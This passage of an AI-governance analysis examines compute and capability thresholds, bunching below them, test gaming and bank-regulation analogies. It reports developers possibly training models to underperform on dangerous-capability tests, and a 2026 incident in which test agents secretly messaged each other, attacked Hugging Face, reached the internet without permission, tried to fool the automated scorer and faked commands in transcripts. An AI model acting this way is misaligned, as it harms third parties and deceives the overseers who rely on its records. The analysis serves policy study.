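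American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, except near the end of the session. The threshold does not have to be exactly right, because a false alarm delays trading by only 15 minutes, and traders can use the time to find out what is going on. Stopping one AI agent for 15 minutes would usually be even less disruptive, but stopping a whole training run for a month is far more so, and the case for an automatic rule there depends much more on how often it would be wrong.

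## Staying just below the line and complying in form only

People who know where a line is and control the quantity it measures can stop just below it. An AI developer chooses how much compute to buy and usually how to test the finished model, whereas traders cannot hold the S&P 500 just short of the 7% fall that can halt trading. Economists call the resulting cluster below a line bunching. It is strongest where crossing the line triggers a lump-sum cost, which leaves few people just above the line and many just below it.

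Suppose, with invented figures, that a law imposes duties costing $40 million on anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run x times as large as this threshold is worth 200 × ln(x) million dollars more to the developer than a run at the threshold, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each further 10% increase in compute therefore adds about $19 million in value.

| Planned run, relative to the line | Value of the extra compute | Cost of the duties | Developer's choice |
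|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | $10 million | $40 million | Cut back to the line |
| 1.10 | $19 million | $40 million | Cut back to the line |
| 1.20 | $36 million | $40 million | Cut back to the line |
| 1.25 | $45 million | $40 million | Go ahead |
| 1.50 | $81 million | $40 million | Go ahead |

The two sides are equal when ln(x) = 0.2, so x ≈ 1.22. Every developer planning a run between 1.00 and about 1.22 times the line cuts back to the line.

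This ignores the money a developer saves by buying less compute. If each developer had planned to buy compute until the last dollar spent returned exactly one dollar, cutting back to the line would cost it 200 × (ln(x) + 1/x − 1) million dollars. That stays below $40 million until x reaches about 2.03, so the empty region would extend to about twice the line.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the cost of crossing the line. Again leaving out the compute savings, $1 million of paperwork would lead developers to avoid only the range up to 1.005 times the line, while a delay that cost $200 million would lead them to avoid the range up to 2.7 times the line. Legislators can also phase the duties in. If the $40 million cost built up evenly between 1.0 and 1.5 times the line, each extra 1% of the line's compute would add $0.8 million in costs from the duties and at least $1.3 million in value,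 so no developer in the example would cut back.

### How economists measure it

To estimate bunching, economists count how many people or firms there are at each size, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the line, and extend the curve across the line to estimate what the counts would have been without it. If there are too many firms just below the line and too few just above, some have probably moved below it because of the line. The width of the gap above the line can also be used to estimate the cost. An economist who found training runs missing between the line and 1.22 times the line, and who knew what compute was worth, could work back to the $40 million.

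Emmanuel Saez applied the idea to American taxpayers in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010). A kink is a point where the tax on the next dollar rises but the tax on earlier dollars stays the same. Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of a tax credit for low earners, almost all of it among the self-employed, who can adjust the income they report more easily than employees can. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem (2013) studied income tax in Pakistan, where crossing a line raised the tax on all of a person's income. People just above such a line would have taken home more by earning less. Many moved below it, but most people in that range stayed where they were, presumably because they had not noticed or could not easily change their income. A line can therefore be costly to cross even if there is no strong bunching below it.

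### French firms and American banks

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. It also pays more to dismiss ten or more people at once. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 in manufacturing. They found unusually many firms with about 46 to 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50 and unusually few firms just above that.

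They also found fewer large firms than the pattern among small ones would predict, even well past the valley. A fixed cost alone would produce the bulge and the valley but not this lasting shortfall, so they concluded that most of the burden grows with each employee. They estimated that it was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Because French wages do not fall easily to offset this, they estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, compared with 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

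Later work cast doubt on whether the firms were really staying small. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) found a peak at 49 employees in the numbers that employers declare to the tax authorities, but not when it rebuilt each firm's size from the social security records of individual workers. It concluded that a large proportion of employers manipulate the figure they declare. According to IPP, a French institute for policy research, the legal headcount is hard to calculate and misreporting it appears to cost firms little. Garicano and colleagues had allowed for errors in the data, and reported that payroll records gave them similar results, though with a less distinct drop at 50. The two teams therefore disagree about how much growth the law prevented. Similarly, an AI developer that reports using 0.98 × 10²⁶ operations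 to train a model may have kept the training below a 10²⁶ threshold, or may have under-reported it.

American banks face a similar line at $10 billion in assets. Since 2011, a cap has limited the fee that larger banks collect on each debit card payment, cutting the average from about 44 cents to about 24. A bank that handled 100 million payments a year would lose about $20 million a year by crossing the line. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao found that banks bunched below the lines in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that introduced the cap, and used this bunching to estimate what the law cost them. The estimated costs were substantial but well below what banks had claimed. Such evidence is a useful by-product of a bright line, because companies have a reason to exaggerate what a rule costs them, and their behaviour near the line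 is harder to fake.

The debit card rule also shows that drafters have to specify when to measure as well as what to measure. It uses a bank's assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank that is over the line in October can get under it by selling some loans before the year ends.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that reached both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which processed data just as fast but exchanged it at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later did the same with its newer H100, which exchanged data at 900 gigabytes per second, and called the slower version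 the H800.

The rule was meant to hold back China's ability to train powerful AI, but the new chips limited it only slightly. Slower connections make it harder to use thousands of chips together, but good engineers can work around much of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the government rewrote the rule. It dropped the threshold for connection speed, so slowing the connections no longer helped, and set new thresholds for total processing performance and for performance per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on total performance, about 1.3% below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. The new rule still achieved more than the old one, because the H20 had only about 15% of the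 H100's processing performance. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which matters a great deal when people run a finished model, and the new rule had no threshold for memory.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a line in a way that still allowed China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". She was in effect promising to back the fixed rule with case-by-case judgment. That promise was hard to keep. Nvidia designed the H20 around the fixed lines and began selling it in 2024, but the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025, and it let sales resume that summer.

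### Creative compliance

In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this kind of conduct creative compliance. It means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and doing so openly, often with a lawyer's written opinion. Bunching just below a threshold is not always creative compliance. A developer that actually trains a smaller and weaker model to stay under the line has done part of what the legislators wanted.

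McBarnet and Whelan studied company accounts in Britain. The law required a company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts, and defined a subsidiary mainly by whether the parent owned more than half the shares or controlled the make-up of the board. Companies set up entities that they controlled in practice but that just failed both tests, and moved debt into them. This made the companies look healthier to investors than they were. Parliament and the accounting regulators responded by broadening the definitions to consider who had the dominant influence, and by requiring companies to report the substance of a transaction over its legal form.

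McBarnet and Whelan were cautious about treating this as a decisive argument for standards. Businesses dislike uncertainty and press regulators for detailed guidance on what a broad principle allows. When regulators provide it, they draw new lines that advisers can again look for ways around. Courts may also hesitate to punish somebody under a vague principle. A standard can therefore gradually become a rule without any legislator deciding that it should.

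### What counts as training compute

A developer with a model near 10²⁶ operations might be able to stay below the line without changing the model, because the total depends on what the developer counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a compute line leaves open whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data, whether to include work lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and how to count compute for a model that keeps learning while people use it.

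A developer with invented totals could answer these questions in several ways.

| What the developer includes | Running total, in units of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.97 |
| Generating artificial training data | 1.03 |
| Work lost in failed runs | 1.07 |

Estimates of training compute usually include only the first row. California's definition adds the second but does not mention artificial data. The EU, whose line is ten times lower, also explicitly counts artificial data. None of these methods is dishonest, but two put the developer above 10²⁶ and the other two put it below. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit such differences and regulators to respond with audits, at some expense and with little gain in safety. Clear drafting would reduce the problem, though each new training method could bring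 it back.

Companies could also stay below the line by splitting a project between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and passes it to another, which adds 0.3 × 10²⁶. California's total includes the original run, so the second company should probably report 1.1 × 10²⁶, but it may not know how much compute the first one used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) describes a clause in the vetoed SB 1047 that would have applied to anyone who used at least 0.3 × 10²⁶ operations and spent over $10 million to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. The first company's model would not have been covered, so the second could have argued that the clause did not apply.

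California adds together the revenues of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot get under the $500 million revenue test by moving its models into a subsidiary. Lawmakers could go further and ban splitting done to stay below a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a sum to avoid the report is a crime. A prosecutor has to prove the purpose, which takes judgment, but the $10,000 line stays fixed. Pistillo and colleagues also mention proposals to monitor compute use below the thresholds, where evidence of splitting or outsourcing would show up.

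Distillation can put much of a large model's ability into a small one that falls below the line. This is of limited help to a developer under California's law, because a company that trained the large model itself is already covered. It helps more where duties attach to each model separately, as in the EU, or where the large model belongs to somebody else. Small models can be very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small version of OpenAI's 2024 o1 model, which did better than many larger models in coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below 10²⁶.

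Some would prefer to regulate companies that spend more than about $1 billion a year on AI research and development, since that spending is harder to disguise than the compute behind one model. But France's 50-employee threshold also applies to companies, and many of them appear to have got round it. A spending threshold would probably work better because the leading developers spend far more than $1 billion and could not plausibly shrink below it. Smaller rivals near the threshold would still have a reason to move costs elsewhere.

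### Scoring low on the test

A line based on what a model can do encourages the half-hearted testing mentioned earlier. Pistillo and colleagues warn that evaluators can shape results through their choice of methods, and that developers might even train a model to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities.

A less blatant way to get a low score is to run several reasonable versions of a test and report the lowest result. Suppose a model's true score on a biology test is 72 and the line is at 70. The score varies with the wording of the questions and the tools the model has, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Any one version has about a 25% chance of putting the model below the line. If the developer tries five independent versions and reports the lowest score, the chance rises to about 77%. Each version could be defensible on its own, so an auditor would need to see all five. A rule can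 prevent this by fixing the version in advance or by requiring the developer to use the highest of several scores. Anthropic's first replication test took the second approach by letting a model pass a task if it succeeded once in ten tries.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law applying only to developers whose models had dangerous properties would reward developers for not investigating or disclosing those properties. The public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about them. A compute line has an advantage here because nobody can run a training programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing roughly how much compute it uses. This is another argument for a compute line that only starts a review.

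### No bunching shown at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶

No published work has shown that AI training runs cluster just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The worries about AI compute lines are predictions based on developers' incentives and on experience in other industries. Those incentives have been weak so far, because crossing either line has led mostly to assessments and paperwork.

Even strong bunching would be hard to detect. Economists studying French manufacturing had data on about 200,000 firms, whereas only twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks. Pistillo and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If a company trains one leading model a year and each uses 4.5 times as much compute as the last, the chance that one of its models would naturally land between 1.00 and 1.22 times a given line is about 13% (0.2 ÷ ln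 4.5). Across twelve companies, the expected number of models in that range is only 1.6. About one time in five, there would be none by chance, so finding none would be weak evidence of bunching.

Outsiders also have to estimate the compute behind most models, because companies often do not publish it. Garicano and colleagues simulated how data errors affect a bulge like the French one. When the recorded sizes were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, the effect of the law became almost impossible to see. Estimates of AI training compute can easily be off by that much.

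Bunching just below the line may also be rare among the companies that matter most. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the French duties partly as a one-off cost that a firm pays the first time it reaches 50 employees. A firm that has already paid has less reason to stay small. Similarly, an AI developer that has already written a framework and hired people to comply with it saves much less by keeping its next model under the line. Any bunching would probably come from companies approaching the line for the first time. The European Commission is better placed than academics to look for bunching, but developers have to notify it only about models that meet the condition, so it would also need to ask about models just below the line.

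### Not declaring a threshold crossed

A company that decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold can avoid the consequences by not saying so. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that this was one of the company's reasons for rewriting its policy in February. Reaching the higher thresholds would have required very expensive protections or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare them reached and could have misled the public about the risk.

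Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which promised to pause, would lose trust worth $800 million if outsiders proved it had hidden a crossing. If declaring the crossing means a pause that costs $500 million, hiding it is cheaper unless the chance of exposure is above about 63%. If declaring it means $40 million of extra safeguards, hiding it is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. A vague threshold makes hiding a crossing more tempting, because outsiders can rarely prove that a company hid one when reasonable people could disagree about whether it happened.

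Anthropic described a case in which the evidence was vague in this way. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says that it put safeguards in place in cases like this, and its decision on Claude Opus 4 supports that. It had an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, but nobody has produced an example of one that it should have declared crossed and did not. Its November 2026 finding on automated research, made under a policy that no longer required a pause, is what one would expect if milder consequences make companies more candid, though one case can't establish that.

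Even if an automatic duty to stop distorts a company's judgment of risk, it does not follow that companies should drop the duty. Anthropic separated its risk assessment from any such duty. Another policy could keep the duty and have an outside body assess the risk. That would be harder to arrange, since few outside bodies can do the work, but a company that says the duty distorts its judgment has given a reason not to let it judge. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit constraints than to keep commitments nobody would follow, but they objected that the new reports rely largely on what the company says about itself.

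They also point out that keeping the pause and its escape clause would have moved the distortion elsewhere, by giving Anthropic a reason to argue that its own model added little to the total risk even when this was false.

### How people game a standard

Companies subject to a standard have no number to stay below, so they try to influence the person who decides. The easiest way is to choose the evidence. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) measured this in medicine by examining 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them (51%) positive, but 94% of the trials published in journals appeared positive, because most of the unsuccessful ones either went unpublished or were published in a way that made them look successful. Doctors who weighed all the evidence they could find were therefore relying on a biased selection,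 while the agency knew about the unsuccessful trials because companies had to register trials before knowing the results.

AI has no comparable register. A developer that argues its model is below a threshold can run twenty tests and report only the twelve most reassuring. A sceptical judge should assume the worst about any result left out, but she can do so only if she knows the test was run. A rule requiring developers to list their planned tests in advance and report every result would still let the judge weigh the results as she saw fit. Developers could get around this rule by running informal trials first and registering only the tests they expected to pass, so an auditor would also need access to the company's testing records.

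Developers can also try to influence the judge. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (1974) that parties who go to court repeatedly have an advantage over those who go once. Repeat parties know the officials, and they can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight those likely to set a helpful precedent. Frontier developers will deal with an AI regulator several times a year, while the people a dangerous model might harm will probably never do so. A developer might bring its safest borderline model first, win an exemption, and cite the decision when it brings a riskier one. Developers also lobby over the standard before anyone applies it, which was Bullock's complaint about Anthropic.

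Framing can change a decision even if every statement is true. For example, Anthropic publicly described an acceleration as "less than a factor of 2" when it was about 1.97 by the company's own figures. Whoever writes the first draft of an assessment usually chooses the wording, and for AI that is nearly always the developer.

Nobody knows whether people game rules or standards more. Nearly all the measured cases involve rules, because gaming a fixed line leaves evidence that economists can measure, such as a cluster of firms at 49 employees or a chip that scores 2,368. The antidepressant study was possible only because the agency kept a complete record to compare with the published one. If a regulator judged AI models case by case, on evidence the developers had chosen, researchers would have no such record.

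## What happens to a fixed line when the technology changes

A line can stop serving its purpose even if nobody tries to get around it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers often cannot write a rule in terms of the thing they care about, so they use a proxy. It calls a rule misspecified when the proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose, either because the drafters chose it carelessly or because the technology changed.

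In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of powerful computers that hostile countries could use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. From 1991 it defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, and foreign companies sold them too, so the rule cost American companies sales while doing less and less for security. The Clinton administration raised the line to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then raised it three times in 2000, finally to 85,000 million. The line rose 436-fold in nine years, roughly doubling every year.

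Raising the threshold worked for a while. But in the late 1990s engineers learned to link large numbers of cheap computers into clusters that could outperform most supercomputers. Whatever threshold the government set, a buyer could get around it by building a cluster from machines that were each below it. The government still used the same measure until 2006. According to the article, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

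### Training compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, the same as Anthropic's estimate for better algorithms. The pace may have risen since. METR found that benchmark scores at Anthropic had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before. The last row of the table assumes that algorithmic progress has sped up by as much everywhere, though nobody has shown this.

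| Compute needed for the same performance | Gain after two years | Compute that then matches 10²⁶ operations today |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.3-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Halves every 8 months | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Halves every 5 months | 28-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Halves every 8 months, sped up 1.9 times | 52-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |

On the central estimate, a developer in two years could use an eighth of the compute to train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today, and would have no duties under California's law. A legislature could try to correct for this by lowering the line on a schedule, but the right pace would be hard to choose because the table's slowest and fastest rows differ by a factor of 16.

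Developers also improve models after the main training run, using little compute. Anthropic put these gains at threefold a year. Combined with better algorithms, that makes 8.4-fold a year and about 70-fold in two years. A model can also do better by working longer on each question, but training totals don't include that compute because it is used only when the model runs. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments on California's plans, replies that among models given the same time to think, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Training compute therefore still helps to rank models, even if it no longer shows how capable any one of them is.

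Hours after Amodei published his proposals for a legal waiting period, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different proxy. They suggested limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, so unlike compute it reflects improvements in algorithms. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare. A fixed perplexity limit would therefore still become outdated as reasoning methods improve.

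Which way drafters should move a compute line depends on its purpose. A line meant to catch models that are dangerous in themselves has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch only the leading models has to rise, because training compute grows fourfold to fivefold a year, making the largest runs about 20 times larger after two years. A line that stays fixed will probably be wrong for both purposes.

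Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute as an initial filter that selects which models to evaluate. The filter misses dangerous models below the line, but regulators can set the line low enough at the start to allow for drift. On the central estimate, setting it at 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶ allows for about 27 months of drift.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on the compute thresholds in the law, while its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* does not. If the legal thresholds stay fixed while algorithms improve, only the *Preparedness Framework* may cover some of the company's dangerous models.

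### Tests with a ceiling

A test score stops working as a trigger when models reach the top of the test, as Astra did on ExploitBench. METR had a similar problem with its time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

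Suppose a regulator had set a trigger at 40 hours, a working week. METR's tasks could not show whether a model had crossed it. If horizons doubled every four months, models would go from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months, leaving testers little time to build new tasks. Tests with longer tasks also take more work to build. A set of 100 tasks, each timed by three people who needed 40 hours, would take 12,000 hours of skilled work, or more than six years of one person's time.

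A trigger at 12 hours would still work, because the existing tasks can show that a model has passed it. Saturation does the most harm to the higher thresholds, which usually carry the heaviest consequences. It also weakens rules that compare a new model with an old one, because two models that both score 100% look equally dangerous.

A company that applies its thresholds by judgment can also run out of them. Within eight weeks of Astra's designation as Critical, a second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, met the same threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges a tenth as much per token for Terra as for Astra and suggests using Terra to copy invoices into accounting software. Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. But OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so a later model could be far better at hacking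 than either without crossing a new threshold.

### Harm by a route nobody named

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for METR, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the attacking agents were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

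OpenAI's thresholds did not describe this danger well. Below the Critical level, OpenAI tied its safeguards mainly to release. Its framework also called for protection against misbehaving models in heavy internal use, but OpenAI had argued in February that this applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI classed that ability as a Research Category and had set no threshold for it. The company's firmest requirements concerned people misusing a released model, but the harm came during a test, from agents that nobody had told to attack Hugging Face.

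Hacking was a named danger, though, and some experts thought the research model had already reached Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who thought a plain reading of the definition supported that view. He also saw room for dispute, because the definition mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents may not have used the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. If the experts were right, the threshold described the ability adequately, and the problem was that OpenAI had not recognized before the attack that the model had crossed it.

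A cruder rule might have done better. A law could require isolation and constant monitoring whenever a model above a certain compute line can run code, without specifying a danger. Such a rule would not depend on anyone having foreseen agents that cheat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test or training run that used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. However, broad precautions require a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that its wider monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors.

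### Rewriting the line

Supporters of fixed lines reply that the lines can be rewritten. Arnold and Bernardo agree that any threshold will go out of date and call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". The final version of SB 1047 had almost no provision for updating beyond an adjustment for inflation.

The simplest way to update a fixed line is a scheduled review, like the one California requires every year. Developers know when the line might change and can plan for it. But on the central estimate, a compute line that was right at one review is 2.8 times too high by the next, and about eight times too high if the legislature takes another year to act. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* adds that American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, although reviews often work well in other countries.

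Giving an agency the power to move a line removes the wait for a legislature. The European Commission can already move the EU's compute line. American agencies normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule, but they can sometimes skip these steps. When the Department of Commerce rewrote its chip rule in October 2023, the new rule took effect in less than a week. But Nvidia had already been offering the A800 for most of a year, so most of the delay came before the announcement.

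Delegation also has drawbacks. The agency needs experts, developers find it harder to plan, and legislators worry that officials will stretch the law to cover ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause that limits future changes, for example to the most advanced models in some field or to those that substantially increase a named harm. The clause would also settle whether the line should rise or fall. A purpose clause may also help courts. In 1992 Congress wrote a law on home music copying with digital tape recorders in mind. When MP3 players arrived, a court followed the law's definition even though it recognised that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". With a clear statement of purpose, the court might have decided differently.

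A rule with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it. This prevents a bad line from surviving through neglect, but neglect can also end a good one. The law behind American export controls expired in 1994 and again in 2001, and each time the president kept the controls going under emergency powers. For AI, it would be safer if a stricter line automatically replaced an expired one. If the compute line fell to a third of its previous level each year unless the agency decided to keep it, neglect would lead to too many reviews instead of too few. Small developers would bear much of the cost of the extra reviews.

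None of these methods helps once the proxy has failed, as the supercomputer rule did when clusters arrived. For the next few years, a lower compute line would still catch the right models, so *Beyond the threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far when it argues that moving the line cannot solve the problem of improving efficiency. But if the line had to fall eightfold every two years, it would reach about 2 × 10²³ operations after six years, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At that level the line would catch many harmless models, and regulators would need to measure something else.

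A line that is easy to change is also a weaker commitment. A developer about to cross it can put its effort into persuading the agency to move it, and a rival deciding whether to hold back cannot rely on it staying the same. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to change slowly for this reason, but slow change lets a line drift as the technology changes. One compromise is to let an agency tighten a line within days and loosen it only after a long delay. The supercomputer controls show the drawback. The right change there was nearly always to loosen them, and a two-year delay would have lost American companies more sales. Such a delay seems justified for a line that guards against a pandemic, and much less so for one that triggers paperwork.

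Another compromise is to let the agency replace a test quickly while the consequence stays fixed, provided the new test catches every model the old one caught. The limits Altman and Brockman propose offer less assurance than either compromise. They would change as trust in safety techniques grows, and InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them or what governments would do.

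### Whether judgment anticipated the surprises

OpenAI's staff had some evidence before the Hugging Face attack and were free to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

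A rule that stopped any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission would have applied in May. Somebody would have had to think of it first, and it would probably have interrupted a lot of harmless work. Still, supporters of case-by-case judgment argue that people can use evidence nobody thought to list, but here people had such evidence and carried on.

Outside experts did not foresee the details either. Even after OpenAI's first announcement, Cotra assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were looking for the answers to their tasks. She also found that in about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, agents had pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but human reviewers rely on the same transcripts, so a model that alters the record can mislead both a fixed test and a careful reviewer.

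After the attack, OpenAI adopted some fixed rules of its own. If its monitoring raises the most serious kind of alert and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release, but those reviews still depend on judgment.

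Case-by-case judgment did better after the surprise. OpenAI changed its monitoring and replaced a saturated hacking test within weeks, whereas the American government kept a useless measure of supercomputers for years. The list of dangers that OpenAI's staff are supposed to judge has changed more slowly. The company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its framework, but in late October it was still rating models under the April 2025 version.

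## Mandatory triggers and supervisory discretion in bank regulation

Before 1991, American bank supervisors could largely decide what to do about a bank in trouble. Since then, Congress has required them to act once a bank falls below certain thresholds, while leaving them free to act earlier. Hundreds of banks have failed under the newer rules, so there is a record of how the thresholds and the supervisors' judgment each performed, but AI has no comparable record.

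### Forbearance in the savings-and-loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and many soon owed more than their assets were worth. Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, could have closed the insolvent ones. Instead it cut the capital that thrifts had to hold from 5% of deposits to 3%, and let them use accounting methods that made them look healthier. Economists call this forbearance, meaning that a supervisor has grounds to act against a firm but chooses not to.

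The Board had reasons to wait. In 1983 closing the insolvent thrifts would have cost an estimated $25 billion, and the fund that insured their deposits held about $6 billion. Interest rates might also fall, as they later did. But waiting was dangerous because of the incentives facing the owners of insolvent thrifts.

Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. Closing it today would cost the deposit insurer $5 million. The owners have already lost their stake, so they may as well back a property scheme with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million. They end up with $15 million if it succeeds, and the insurer pays $35 million if it fails. The scheme raises the insurer's expected cost from $5 million to $17.5 million, and the depositors have no reason to object because the insurer will repay them.

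Politicians also pressed for delay. In 1987 five senators who had received campaign money from the owner of Lincoln Savings met the regulators investigating it. Examiners recommended seizing the thrift that year, but the government waited until 1989, and the failure cost it about $3 billion.

More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, 2000) puts the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers bore about $124 billion. This total is six times the 1983 estimate, although some of the later losses came from a collapse in property prices that would have hurt sound thrifts too.

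Supervisors of ordinary banks were also slow to use their powers. *Bank Supervision* (1991), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. It found that the three federal regulators had wide discretion and all preferred to work informally with banks. GAO thought they should have acted more strongly in 37 of the cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, though regulators may have chosen those powers for banks they thought they could save. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would require prompt action when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices.

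### Prompt Corrective Action

Congress adopted part of this idea in December 1991. Its law on Prompt Corrective Action, the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, requires regulators to act as a bank's capital declines. Capital is the owners' share of a bank's funding, and it takes the first losses. A bank with $100 million in assets and $8 million in capital can lose $8 million before depositors or their insurer lose anything.

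Regulators compare a bank's capital with its total assets (the leverage ratio) and with its risk-weighted assets. In the risk-weighted total, an ordinary business loan counts in full and a government bond counts for little or nothing. Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' equity, and total capital adds some weaker kinds. The table shows the thresholds in force during the 2008 financial crisis.

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | What the law requires |
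|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No payment to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days, and limits on growth, acquisitions and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | At least one intervention from a list, and no bonuses or raises for senior executives without approval |
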